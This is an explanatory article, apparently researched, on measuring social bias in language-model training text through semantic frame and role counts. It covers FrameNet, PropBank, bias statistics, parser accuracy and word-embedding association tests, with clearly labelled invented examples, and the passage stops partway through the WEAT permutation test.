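# Semantic frame analysis for finding social biases in the text that trains language models

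## Semantic frames, roles and social bias in text

"The man killed the woman" and "The woman killed the man" use the same words to describe opposite events. Semantic frame analysis identifies the difference by labeling who plays which role. A semantic frame is a description of a type of situation and the roles that people and things play in it. Both sentences evoke the Killing frame, which has the roles Killer and Victim. The man is the Killer in the first sentence and the Victim in the second. Software that only checks which words occur together can't distinguish the two sentences, but software that labels frames and roles can, and it can add up the results over millions of sentences.

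The totals show how a body of text portrays women, men, ethnic groups or any other group the software can recognise. Researchers have analysed film scripts, Wikipedia biographies, books, news reports and web forums this way. The Word Embedding Association Test, a well-known alternative, relies on which words appear near each other, so it largely misses who did what to whom.

Much of the interest in such totals comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. It repeatedly predicts a word from the words around or before it and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) used two early OpenAI models: GPT, trained on fiction books, and GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of English web text. Corpora have since grown far larger. The model learns grammar,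 facts and habits of portrayal through the same procedure. If most Victims in the text are women, guessing that the next Victim is a woman will usually be right, so the model learns to guess that. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Dev and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing worry that models reflect, spread and amplify the stereotypes of the society that wrote the text. A skewed corpus shows developers where to look for bias, but it doesn't settle how the finished model behaves, because they usually train the model further.

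### Fillmore's frames and the Berkeley database

The linguist Charles Fillmore developed frames of this kind to fix problems with his earlier theory of roles. *FrameNet at 25* (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024) traces the history to 1968, when Fillmore proposed a short list of universal roles that would serve for every verb. When a janitor opens a door with a key, the janitor is the Agentive, the door is the Objective and the key is the Instrumental. During the 1970s, linguists could not agree how finely to divide the roles, and they had no reliable tests for telling one role from another. The rule that each participant bears exactly one role also failed on some of the data. Fillmore later compared the situation to a filing system in which the "MISCELLANEOUS" box holds more than all the other boxes together.

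The replacement starts from the situation and defines roles for each situation separately. *An alternative to checklist theories of meaning* (Fillmore, 1975) tied frames to typical scenes, where a scene can be any coherent piece of human experience. By the time of *Frame Semantics* (Fillmore, 1982), this had become a research programme for word meaning in general. For example, nobody can understand the word "alimony" without knowing something about marriage, law and money, and a dictionary definition relies on that knowledge without stating it.

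The standard example is the commercial transaction frame, which has a Buyer, a Seller, Goods and Money. "Kim bought the book" foregrounds the Buyer and leaves out the Seller, while "Sascha sold the books" does the reverse. The choice of verb therefore determines whose perspective a sentence presents and whom it can leave out without sounding incomplete. This is most of the reason frames are useful for studying portrayal.

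Fillmore founded FrameNet in 1997 at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley to record such frames for English. Each entry defines a frame in prose, lists and defines its roles, which FrameNet calls frame elements, and lists the words that evoke the frame. Each role is specific to its frame, so Killer is a role in Killing but not in the frame for buying. FrameNet's *Glossary* reserves the label "core" for elements essential to a frame's meaning, so time, place and manner are usually not core.

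The database lists each sense of a word separately. The University of Colorado's *kill-v; 8 Senses* links only one of the verb's eight senses, causing death, to the Killing frame. The frame therefore excludes killing an engine, a bottle of brandy or a proposal. The University of Colorado's *Predicate* entry for "murder" places both the verb and the noun in the Killing frame. Counting by frame thus groups different words for the same kind of event and leaves out uses of those words that mean something else.

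Producing each entry is slow. One group of researchers drafts the frame and reads dozens of real sentences, sometimes hundreds, to clarify the definitions and the list of words and to collect examples of every grammatical pattern the words occur in. A second group then marks which part of each example sentence fills which element. In the project's manual, *FrameNet II*, Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues (2016) give the sentence "Matilde fried the catfish in a heavy iron skillet", where Matilde is the Cook, the catfish is the Food and the skillet is the Heating_instrument. Boas and colleagues count 1,224 frames, more than 13,000 word senses and more than 200,000 hand-annotated instances. Developers use those annotations to train frame-semantic parsers, which label new text automatically but make many errors.

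FrameNet annotators record the roles that a sentence leaves empty, which matters especially for work on bias. "The woman was killed" names a Victim but no Killer, and an annotator marks the gap. A tally of filled roles alone would miss such gaps, which are common. For the verb "replace", Boas and colleagues report 95 annotated sentences, of which 58 name the Agent as the subject and 37 do not name an Agent at all.

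One event can also have a different frame for each side's view of it. "Amazon hired 200 new content specialists" evokes Hiring, the employer's view, while "I signed on with Amazon" evokes Get_a_job, the employee's view. If a corpus mostly describes men as getting jobs and companies as hiring women, the frame counts for men and women will differ even though the events are the same. FrameNet links both frames to a shared parent, Employment_start, so an analyst can merge them or keep them apart, and this choice changes what the count measures.

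The gaps in FrameNet's coverage are a weakness. In 2005 Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky pointed out that the database then had two senses of "spoil", as in meat that spoils and spoiling for a fight, which together made up less than 3% of the verb's uses in the British National Corpus. Spoiling a child was missing. Boas and colleagues answer that this is like faulting a dictionary that has reached M for having no entries under Z. That seems a fair defence of the lexicographers, but the gaps still matter when measuring bias, because situations without a frame aren't counted and the results don't show that they are missing. FrameNet also describes English, and *Cross-Lingual Frame Comparability* (Sikos, 2023) treats how many of its frames hold in other languages as an open question.

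### Other things called roles and frames

Semantic role labelling marks who does what to whom. It can be done without naming any frame, and much of the research on portrayal does it this way, using labels from the PropBank project. *PropBank Comes of Age* (Pradhan, Bonn and colleagues, 2022) explains that each sense of a verb has its own numbered roles. ARG0 is the participant most like an agent, the one that acts, and ARG1 is the participant most like a patient, the one that the action affects. For "kill", the University of Colorado's *kill v* defines ARG0 as the killer and ARG1 as the corpse.

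PropBank's senses are coarse, though. In the *Wall Street Journal* sentences of University of Rochester's *kill.01*, ARG0 covers an assassin who kills a judge, the House of Representatives when it kills a handful of spending projects, and an earthquake that kills more than fifty people. FrameNet has a separate element, *Cause*, for deaths without a killer. PreMOn's *Cause* entry, from an online edition of FrameNet's data, gives the example of a rockslide that killed climbers.

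| Sentence | FrameNet | PropBank |
|---|---|---|
| The man killed the woman | Killer: the man; Victim: the woman | ARG0: the man; ARG1: the woman |
| The woman killed the man | Killer: the woman; Victim: the man | ARG0: the woman; ARG1: the man |
| The woman was killed | Victim: the woman; Killer marked as missing | ARG1: the woman |
| The rockslide killed the climbers | Cause: the rockslide; Victim: the climbers | ARG0: the rockslide; ARG1: the climbers |
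| The council killed the proposal | Outside the Killing frame | ARG0: the council; ARG1: the proposal |

Which scheme is better depends on the research question. PropBank's labels suit a count of how often women act, across all verbs, because ARG0 means roughly the same thing for every verb. Counting how often women kill requires the frame, or some other way to exclude uses such as a council killing a proposal. Neither scheme records whether acting in a given way makes someone look powerful or weak, but connotation frames add this information for individual verbs.

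Social Bias Frames have little in common with Fillmore's frames besides the name. Sap and colleagues designed them to capture what an offensive remark implies. Their example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners take to mean that women are less qualified. A FrameNet annotator would find the Hiring frame in this sentence, with "we" as the Employer and the women as the people to hire. Those labels leave out the insult, which the listener infers.

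Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers in the United States and Canada to annotate 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with three workers per post. The workers marked whether a post was offensive, whether the writer seemed to intend offence, whether it was lewd and whether it targeted a group. If it targeted a group, they named the group and described the implied stereotype in their own words. This produced about 34,000 pairs of groups and implications. Any two workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, which is respectable for such a question but still leaves a lot of disagreement. Of the workers, 82% were white. The models that the researchers trained on the data were good at predicting whether a post projected bias but poor at spelling out the implication.

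In media studies, a frame is the angle of a story. Asghari and Nenno (2025) discuss this sense alongside FrameNet's in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*. They quote the political scientist Robert Entman, for whom framing means selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. For example, a politician on trial talks of a "witch hunt" and the prosecutor talks of the "rule of law", but in FrameNet's terms both are describing a trial, with a defendant and a court. Angle is a level above these labels, though it can affect which roles are filled. A reporter who writes "a woman was killed" and never mentions a killer has chosen an angle, and that choice leaves the killer's role empty.

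### Four kinds of portrayal

A corpus can slight a group in at least four ways, and frame analysis is much better at finding some of them than others.

A text can leave a group out. Counting roles doesn't capture people who never appear, so detecting an omission requires comparing the text with an outside figure, such as the group's share of the population or of a profession. Davani and colleagues point out that marginalised communities are also often missing from the datasets that researchers use to test models for stereotypes, partly because people write less about them.

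Text can be biased in which frames, or types of situation, it places a group in. For example, women might appear mostly in sentences about marriage and men mostly in sentences about work, even if no sentence puts anyone in a demeaning role.

A text can show bias in the roles it gives a group. Men and women might appear equally often in sentences about dismissal, with the men doing the firing and the women losing the jobs. Counting frames would miss this difference, so an analyst has to count frame elements to find it.

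Text can also state a generalisation, such as that women are less qualified or that a nationality is lazy. A single sentence is enough to show this kind of bias, without any counting. When the generalisation is only implied, as in the remark about lowering standards, frame labels will probably miss it.

A corpus could contain no sexist statements and still put women in the Victim role nine times out of ten. A developer who only filters out openly sexist sentences before training a model would leave this imbalance in place.

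### When a skew is a bias

A skew is a measured difference in how often two groups appear in a frame or role, with no judgement about whether that difference is good or bad. A stereotype is a generalised belief that links a social group with a trait, behaviour or role. Davani and colleagues break it into five parts: the group, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. A frame count can supply the group, the attribute and some measure of the association, but not the believers or the context. Context affects how much a skew matters, so the same skew can matter much less in some places than in others. Davani and colleagues note, for example, that anti-African-American stereotypes prevalent in the United States are less prevalent in South Asia, where skin colour does not correspond to race or nationality in the same way.

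Representational harm is the harm a portrayal does in itself when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or treats it as if it did not exist. Researchers contrast it with allocational harm, where a system denies someone a job, a loan or some other good.

People disagree about which skews should be called "bias". In a corpus, men might fill the Killer role far more often than women. Part of that difference reflects the world, because men commit most homicides. Part may come from the choice of texts, since newspapers choose which killings to cover and whoever builds the corpus chooses which newspapers to include. Part may also come from wording, if reporters name male killers but avoid naming female ones, or the reverse. The count combines these causes, and separating them requires crime statistics to measure the difference in the world, a second corpus to check the effect of text choice, and several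 reports of the same event to compare wording.

Davani and colleagues stress that an over-represented association need not be a stereotype. For example, French kings in the 1600s were white, so a corpus that shows them as white is correct. But an accurate corpus can still teach a model to expect a man to run a company if few women did so in the years the corpus covers. Readers who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether that is a faithful record or a bias.

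In *Moving beyond harm*, Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) argue that bias is not an ethical notion on its own, so someone who finds a bias still has to say what is wrong with it, whom it wrongs and how. To see how often researchers do this, they examined a random sample of 50 papers from 2022 on discrimination by language technology. Only 22 contained any attempt to explain their ethical claims. The usual argument was that a system is bad because it is biased, and that it is biased because its training data is biased.

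They do not think "harm" fixes this. A person whom a court punishes for breaking the law suffers harm without necessarily being wronged. They also think people can be wronged without being harmed, and give the example of workers in Kenya who earned about two dollars an hour cleaning toxic material out of ChatGPT's output. They hold that this arrangement is unjust even if the pay is good locally and the work did no psychological damage. They want researchers to argue about injustice instead, and to look beyond the system and its data to the institutions around them.

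The argument about "bias" is persuasive, and accepting it changes little for researchers who measure bias. A ratio of Killers to Victims is still as useful as before, but anyone who objects to it first needs to say why. The case for "injustice" is less clear. Schulz and colleagues concede that people also dispute the meaning of justice, so changing the word doesn't settle the disagreement. Their complaint about blaming the data does apply to frame analysis, though, because a method that counts roles in text will always tend to find the problem in the text.

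## How parsed sentences become a bias score

To count the roles that social groups play in text, the analyst first chooses the groups to compare and lists the words that mark their members. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) used eight words for women (female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers and daughter) and eight similar words for men. Such a short list misses people mentioned only as "the nun", "Maria" or "the senator". Adding first names catches more people, but some names belong to both sexes, and names are a poor guide to religion or ethnicity. Writers also tend to mention someone's ethnicity only when they think it matters to the story, so the sentences that an ethnic word list finds are not typical of sentences about that group.

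A coreference resolution program then links each pronoun to the person it refers to. In "Ana met Luis in 1990. She married him two years later", it links "she" to Ana and "him" to Luis. A study of nationality needs these links because "she" doesn't indicate where Ana comes from, but a study of gender can often do without them because the pronoun itself indicates gender. A program that has learned to associate surgeons with men may wrongly link "she" to a nurse mentioned in the same sentence as a surgeon, in which case the stereotype comes from the program rather than the text.

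### Finding the frame and the roles

A frame-semantic parser then labels each sentence. *Frame-Semantic Parsing with Softmax-Margin Segmental RNNs and a Syntactic Scaffold* (2017) describes the usual order of steps: finding the words, called triggers or targets, that evoke frames, choosing a frame for each of them, and finding the stretch of text that fills each role.

Frame Semantic Transformer, a free program that Chanin (2023) presented in *Open-source Frame Semantic Parsing*, uses a small language model called T5 for all of this. In Chanin's example, "It was no use trying the lift," the program first copies the sentence with an asterisk before each of the triggers, "trying" and "lift".

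To choose a frame for "trying", the program reduces the word to its stem and looks it up in FrameNet's word lists, which give seven candidates, including Tasting, Try_defendant and Attempt_means. T5 receives the sentence and the candidates and picks Attempt_means, the frame for trying out a way of doing something. For "lift", the candidates include Theft and Body_movement, and T5 picks Connecting_architecture, which covers parts of a building that connect other parts. T5 isn't limited to these candidates, because FrameNet's lists leave out many words that can evoke a frame.

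To find the roles, the program gives T5 the sentence again with the frame's name and all its frame elements. For Attempt_means, these include Agent, Means, Goal and Place. T5 labels "the lift" as the Means and leaves out the Agent, since the sentence doesn't mention who was trying.

The parser returns stretches of text, and the analyst must work out which person each one refers to. If the Victim is "the young woman's father", a program that searches for any word on the female list will count a woman. A similar search of the male list will count "his wife" as a man because of the word "his". Checking only the main noun of each phrase avoids most of these mistakes.

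Further cleanup depends on the project. Ash, Gauthier and Widmer (2022), in *RELATIO*, labelled agents, verbs and patients in US Congressional speeches without using FrameNet. They merged different names for the same thing, such as "Former President Reagan" and "Ronald Reagan", and marked negated verbs, so that "did not lose" became "not-lose". Negation matters for frames too, because "she never married" evokes the same frame as "she married". They also tried grouping similar verbs automatically, but gave up because the software kept putting opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" together. Some FrameNet frames include opposites by design. Forming_relationships, for example, covers both marrying and divorcing, so a high score for that frame doesn't show which of the two the text is about.

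### Comparing two groups

In an invented example, women appear in 10,000 clauses of a corpus and men in 20,000, and each group appears 300 times in the Forming_relationships frame.

| Invented counts | In Forming_relationships | In all other frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | a = 300 | b = 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Men | c = 300 | d = 19,700 | 20,000 |

The rate is the share of a group's clauses that fall in the frame:

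Rate for women = a / (a + b) = 300 / 10,000 = 3.0%

Rate for men = c / (c + d) = 300 / 20,000 = 1.5%

The odds compare clauses inside the frame with clauses outside it, and the odds ratio divides the women's odds by the men's:

Odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d) = (300 / 9,700) / (300 / 19,700) = 2.03

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For a frame this rare, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of the two rates, which is 2.

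In this example, the 300 clauses about women and the 300 about men could be the same clauses, each describing a woman marrying a man. The text would then mention marriage equally often for both sexes, and the ratio would be about 2 only because the text mentions women half as often in clauses about anything else.

Odds ratios are awkward to compare because they are lopsided: a frame that is twice as common for women scores about 2, and one that is twice as common for men scores about 0.5. Taking the natural logarithm turns these into 0.69 and −0.69. The logarithm also has a simple standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance:

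Log odds ratio = ln(2.03) = 0.71

Standard error = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = 0.083

95% interval = exp(0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.083) = 1.73 to 2.39

The smallest counts dominate the standard error, so a frame with only five clauses for each group gives a very wide interval however large the corpus is. The formula also assumes that the clauses are independent, which they usually aren't. For example, one long article about a royal wedding can supply fifty clauses about the same couple. Resampling whole articles many times and recomputing the ratio each time gives a more realistic and usually wider interval.

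Many studies report pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead. It compares how often a group and a frame occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(group, frame) = ln[ p(group and frame) / (p(group) × p(frame)) ]

In the invented corpus, the two groups appear 30,000 times, 600 of them (2%) in Forming_relationships. Women's rate of 3% is 1.5 times this average, so their PMI is ln(1.5) = 0.41. Men's rate is 0.75 times the average, which gives a PMI of −0.29. The difference is 0.69, or ln(2).

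Valentini and colleagues show that the difference between two PMIs always equals the logarithm of the ratio of the rates, which is close to the log odds ratio for rare events. An analyst can therefore use the standard error above for either measure. Valentini and colleagues counted which words occur within ten words of "she", "man" and other gendered words. In English Wikipedia, they found that "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones. To apply the measure to frames, an analyst replaces "occurs near" with "fills a role in the frame".

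PMI has a practical advantage over scores from word embeddings. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that embedding scores partly reflect how common a word is, even in a randomly shuffled corpus. PMI didn't have this problem, although it leaned slightly towards men for common and rare words alike.

### Counting roles inside a frame

The invented corpus also contains the Killing frame, which accounts for 1% of clauses for both groups, or 100 clauses for women and 200 for men. The odds ratio is 1, so a study that counts only frames would report no difference between women and men.

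However, women are the Victim in 80 of their 100 clauses, and men in 60 of their 200. If they are the Killer in the rest, the odds of being the Victim are 80 to 20 for women and 60 to 140 for men, which gives an odds ratio of 9.3, with a 95% interval from about 5.2 to 16.6.

The size of the bias depends on the denominator. The figure of 9.3 compares how often women and men are the ones killed when the text describes a killing. Women are the Victim in 0.8% of all their clauses and men in 0.3% of theirs, so by that measure the ratio is only 2.7. Both figures are correct, but either is easy to misread if a report leaves out its denominator.

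### Testing hundreds of frames

Most analysts test more than two frames. If the text treats women and men identically, an analyst who tests 1,000 frames and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time can still expect about 50 false alarms.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Valentini and colleagues used, deals with this. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 frames and a limit of 5%, the threshold is 0.00005 for the smallest, 0.0001 for the next, and so on in equal steps. The analyst finds the last p-value below its threshold and reports its frame and every frame before it on the list. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported frames at or below 5%. Forming_relationships would easily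 pass, since its log odds ratio is more than eight standard errors from zero.

In very large corpora the correction hardly matters, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. An odds ratio of 1.02 can be significant but too small for any reader to notice, so the size of the ratio is usually more informative than the p-value.

Researchers often drop rare items before testing. Ash and colleagues kept only combinations of agent, verb and patient that occurred at least 50 times between 1994 and 2015. They also required every combination to have both an agent and a patient. These and a few other filters reduced 17.3 million sentences to 1,638 combinations, few enough for a person to read. Requiring an agent suited their study of political speech, but it would be a bad choice for studying violence because it would throw out "the woman was killed" and every other sentence that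 leaves out the killer.

The last step is to read some of the sentences behind each result, which is quick and catches many misleading results that the counts alone don't reveal. One of the most frequent combinations in the speeches was "citizen abide law", with 420 occurrences. It came from politicians talking about "law-abiding citizens", a set phrase that makes no claim about what citizens do. "Crime add category" came out as one of the most negative combinations because Senator Gordon Smith had many times repeated a sentence about adding new categories to the law on hate crimes.

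### How often parsers are right

Researchers test a parser against sentences that people have labelled. Precision is the share of the parser's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the human labels that the parser finds. F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) explains that researchers can score each step separately or all the steps together.

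Chanin scored the steps separately and got an F1 of 0.74 for finding triggers, 0.89 for choosing frames and 0.75 for roles. Open Sesame, an older free parser, was nearly as good at the first two steps but scored only 0.61 for roles.

The newest English results for the whole chain come from Fiumanò, Lazzari and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus*. They retrained the LOME parser on text in ten languages, including Italian and Dutch. In English, it found the trigger and chose the right frame with an F1 of 0.81. Its F1 for roles was about 0.68, even with partial credit for overlapping text, so roughly one role label in three was wrong. The role score includes mistakes carried over from the earlier steps.

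Two studies trained general language models on FrameNet's annotations and tested them on unfamiliar text, using posts from the question site Yahoo Answers. *Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* (Chundru, Poddar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models chose the frame when the trigger was already marked. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (Devasier, Mediratta and Li, 2025) tested how well they identified the roles when given the correct frame.

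| Step | Source | FrameNet's test sentences | Yahoo Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the frame (accuracy) | Chundru and colleagues | 91.9% | 80.7% |
| Finding the roles (F1) | Devasier and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Trigger and frame together (F1) | Fiumanò and colleagues | 0.81 | not tested |
| Roles, whole chain (F1) | Fiumanò and colleagues | 0.68 | not tested |

According to *Robust Semantic Parsing with Adversarial Learning for Domain Generalization* (2019), a 2017 study by Silvana Hartmann and colleagues found that choosing the frame was the main difficulty on new kinds of text. The 2025 results suggest that parsers now have more trouble with roles. Devasier and colleagues blame the drop on slang and poor grammar, but part of it may come from the test itself. They found that the Yahoo annotations use roles FrameNet doesn't define, and they often agreed with their model over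 the human labels. Even so, SEMAFOR, one of the earliest parsers, beat their model on the same posts with a score of 0.57. A good score on FrameNet's own sentences is therefore weak evidence of how well a parser will do on web forums, which are much closer to the text that trains language models.

Gaps in FrameNet make this worse. Fiumanò and colleagues found that 151 of its 1,221 frames never occur in their ten-language corpus, and the English part contains only 788. The most common frame in the English part is Weapon, and Political_locales and Leadership are also in the top five. A parser trained on these texts therefore has far more examples to learn from about arms control than about most of daily life. Devasier and colleagues found that their model's F1 for roles fell from 0.79 to 0.71 on frames missing from its training data, and to 0.52 on missing roles.

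Errors that affect both groups equally do fairly little damage to a ratio. If the parser misses 40% of all relationship clauses for women and men alike, the odds ratio stays close to 2. Unequal errors are the real problem. Suppose that a reader checks the invented relationship clauses and finds that 90% of the labels are right for women but only 70% for men, perhaps because the parser confuses soldiers who "engage" the enemy with couples who get engaged. Ignoring cases that the parser missed, the true counts are 270 for women and 210 for men:

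Corrected odds ratio = (270 / 9,730) / (210 / 19,790) = 2.6

The corrected ratio lies outside the original 95% interval of 1.73 to 2.39. That interval accounts for chance variation but not for wrong labels, and collecting more text wouldn't correct the error they cause. For this reason, researchers who compared events in Wikipedia biographies calibrated their event detector separately for women and men.

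Accuracy also differs between the roles of a single frame. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing* (Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever, 2025) tested four language models on the Killing frame. The best F1 was 83% for the Victim and 71% for the Killer. If women in a corpus are mostly victims and men mostly killers, the parser will probably miss more of the men, and the count will understate how prominent they are in killings.

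But some of these errors don't matter for a study of bias. In a FrameNet sentence about an assassin who climbed the walls and murdered a woman, the annotators marked only the word "who" as the Killer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered "a professional assassin", which counted as a mistake under strict scoring. The model's answer is more useful for studying bias because it shows what kind of person did the killing. The published scores therefore probably understate how well parsers identify the right person, although it's hard to tell by how much.

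### What large language models changed

The 2025 work shows that a general language model trained on FrameNet can roughly match or beat purpose-built parsers. Chundru and colleagues used a small Llama model and scored 91.9% on choosing the frame, just below the previous best of 92.6%. Devasier and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.79 for roles, against a previous best of 0.76.

Prompting a model to identify frames and roles worked less well. Given instructions and a few examples, Chundru and colleagues' model chose the right frame 83.5% of the time. In Devasier and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored only 0.59 for roles. Garat and colleagues did better by restricting the task to a few frames about violence and giving the models up to 400 labelled examples. The examples raised F1 for the Killing frame by 30 to 41 points compared with a definition alone. All these models are now old, so the prompting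 scores are probably out of date.

More recent evidence suggests that much of the difficulty lies in FrameNet's labels. "He left the bank after talking with a friend" describes walking out of a building, while "He left the bank at the age of sixty" describes giving up a job. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) gave models pairs of sentences like these and asked in plain language which of them described, say, someone quitting. GPT-5 was right 99.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.3%, compared with 96.3% for human annotators. When asked to name the FrameNet frame, the same models were right 84.0% and 82.5% of the time.

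The 99% is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 wrote the test sentences itself and Yano and Sasano kept only items that at least two of three people had answered correctly. But the gap of about 15 points is large, and it fits with what Chundru and colleagues observed. Their model and an older parser each made a little over 500 mistakes, and in 296 cases they chose the same wrong frame. One such sentence was about extracting uranium from rock, where many people would also hesitate between Removing and Mining.

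An analyst who cares about who kills whom could instead ask a model exactly that, in plain words, and use FrameNet only to decide which situations to ask about. Running a large model on every sentence of a pretraining corpus would be expensive, but a decent random sample is enough to estimate a ratio. However, the answers can depend on how the question is worded. Joachim Baumann and colleagues found in 2025 that small changes to prompts or settings can distort the labels, and that even leading models gave wrong or misleading labels in about a third of cases. An analyst who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result can report a bias that isn't in the text.

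People can also correct a parser's output. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, October 2025) compared manual, automatic and semi-automatic annotation of 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. Five trained annotators labelled some sentences from scratch and corrected LOME's labels on others.

| | People alone | LOME alone | People correcting LOME |
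|---|---|---|---|
| Different frames per document | 67.9 | 52.7 | 80.9 |
| Required core roles labelled | 95.8% | 34.2% | 90.7% |
| Minutes per sentence | 15.0 | very fast | 13.0 |

The annotators accepted only about 7% of LOME's suggestions without changes, edited 65% and deleted 20%. Starting from the suggestions saved little time, and for seven of the twelve documents, correcting them took at least as long as annotating from scratch. The benefit was that people who started from LOME's suggestions used a wider variety of frames than people working without them. They may have noticed more, or the suggestions may have led them to accept frames they wouldn't have thought of. The experiment can't show which, because Belcavello and colleagues hold that a sentence can have more than one reasonable frame, and so deliberately didn't use a single set of correct answers.

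LOME's 34.2% for core roles is the most important number here for work on bias. It is so low mainly because LOME can label only words in the sentence, while FrameNet's annotators also mark missing roles. If LOME gives a sentence no Killer label, an analyst can't tell whether the writer left the killer out or LOME missed a mention of one. A study of how often news reports leave out the killer would need people to check those sentences.

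### Three questions for any finding

To check whether the labels are right, someone has to read a random sample of the labelled clauses for each group, in the frame that the finding is about. A published F1 score isn't enough, because it averages over all frames and comes from other text. With 100 clauses per group, the margin of error is about 6 points for a precision of 90% and about 9 points for a precision of 70%, which is small enough to notice a gap like the one in the invented example. The reader should also look at some clauses that the parser left out of the frame, to see whether it misses clauses about one group more often. Ideally, the reader doesn't know which result the analyst is hoping for.

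A bias score can fail to capture how a text portrays people even when all the labels are right. A sympathetic history of a famine and a series of lurid crime stories might put women in the Victim role equally often, but few readers would say that they portray women in the same way. A direct test of whether the score matches human judgement is to have people rate passages without seeing the scores, then check whether higher-scoring passages get higher ratings. Valentini and colleagues instead compared their scores for occupations in Wikipedia with women's actual share of those jobs in the United States and found a correlation of 0.69. This is good evidence that the scores follow something real, but it doesn't show whether readers would find the text stereotyped.

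Does the skew survive controls for topic and source? *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) passes on a warning that counts of words occurring together are likely to overgeneralise when a dataset mixes different kinds of text. Counts of frames have the same weakness. Suppose that half of the women's clauses in the invented corpus come from celebrity news, but only an eighth of the men's, and that relationships make up 5% of clauses in celebrity news and 1% everywhere else, for both sexes:

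| Invented counts | Celebrity news | Everything else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in Forming_relationships | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |
| Men in Forming_relationships | 125 of 2,500 (5%) | 175 of 17,500 (1%) | 300 of 20,000 (1.5%) |

The overall odds ratio is still 2.03, but within each kind of text it is exactly 1. The corpus is still biased. Its writers describe women and men in the same way once they have chosen a topic, but half of what they write about women is celebrity news. Rewording the articles wouldn't change that. The corpus would need more articles about women in other areas of life.

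## Word-embedding association tests and what they measured in US social media

Much of the research on bias in text uses word embeddings instead of a parser. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that occur near it in raw text, so nobody has to label frames or roles.

### From neighbouring words to a bias score

Word2vec, one of the standard programs, first gives every word a list of random numbers, often 100 or 300. It then moves through the text a few words at a time. In one version, it predicts each word from its neighbours and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the right word would score higher next time. "Fluid" and "water" both occur near "flow", so these adjustments make their lists more alike, while "steel" mostly occurs near other words and ends up with a different list. GloVe, another common program, first counts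 how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus and then fits the lists to those counts.

The usual measure of how alike two lists are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Two words can have a high cosine without ever occurring together if they occur near the same other words.

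The embeddings in these studies give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas modern language models compute a new list each time a word occurs, depending on the sentence. Social scientists still use fixed embeddings because they can train one set on text from a particular newspaper or city and compare it with a set trained on text from another.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a test for bias based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the psychological test, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of which concepts people associate with each other.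 WEAT uses cosines between word vectors in place of reaction times.

WEAT needs four lists of words: two lists of targets, X and Y, and two lists of attributes, A and B. The association of a single target word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

In an invented example, A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman". The career word "salary" has an average cosine of 0.45 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words, so it scores 0.20. A second career word, "office", scores 0.10. The family words "parents" and "wedding" score −0.10 and −0.20, which means they are closer to the female words.

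The effect size compares the average scores of the two target lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

d = [0.15 − (−0.15)] / 0.183 = 1.64

This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words. Dividing by the number of words would give 1.90. The difference is small for the longer word lists in published studies.

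Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large, a rule of thumb that is misleading for the 1.64 here. The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two lists separate and is a poor guide to how far apart they are. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.64. The standard deviation in the formula includes the gap between the two lists, so d can never be more than 2, however biased the text is.

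A permutation test then checks whether the separation could be luck. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and computes the same statistic for each split:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

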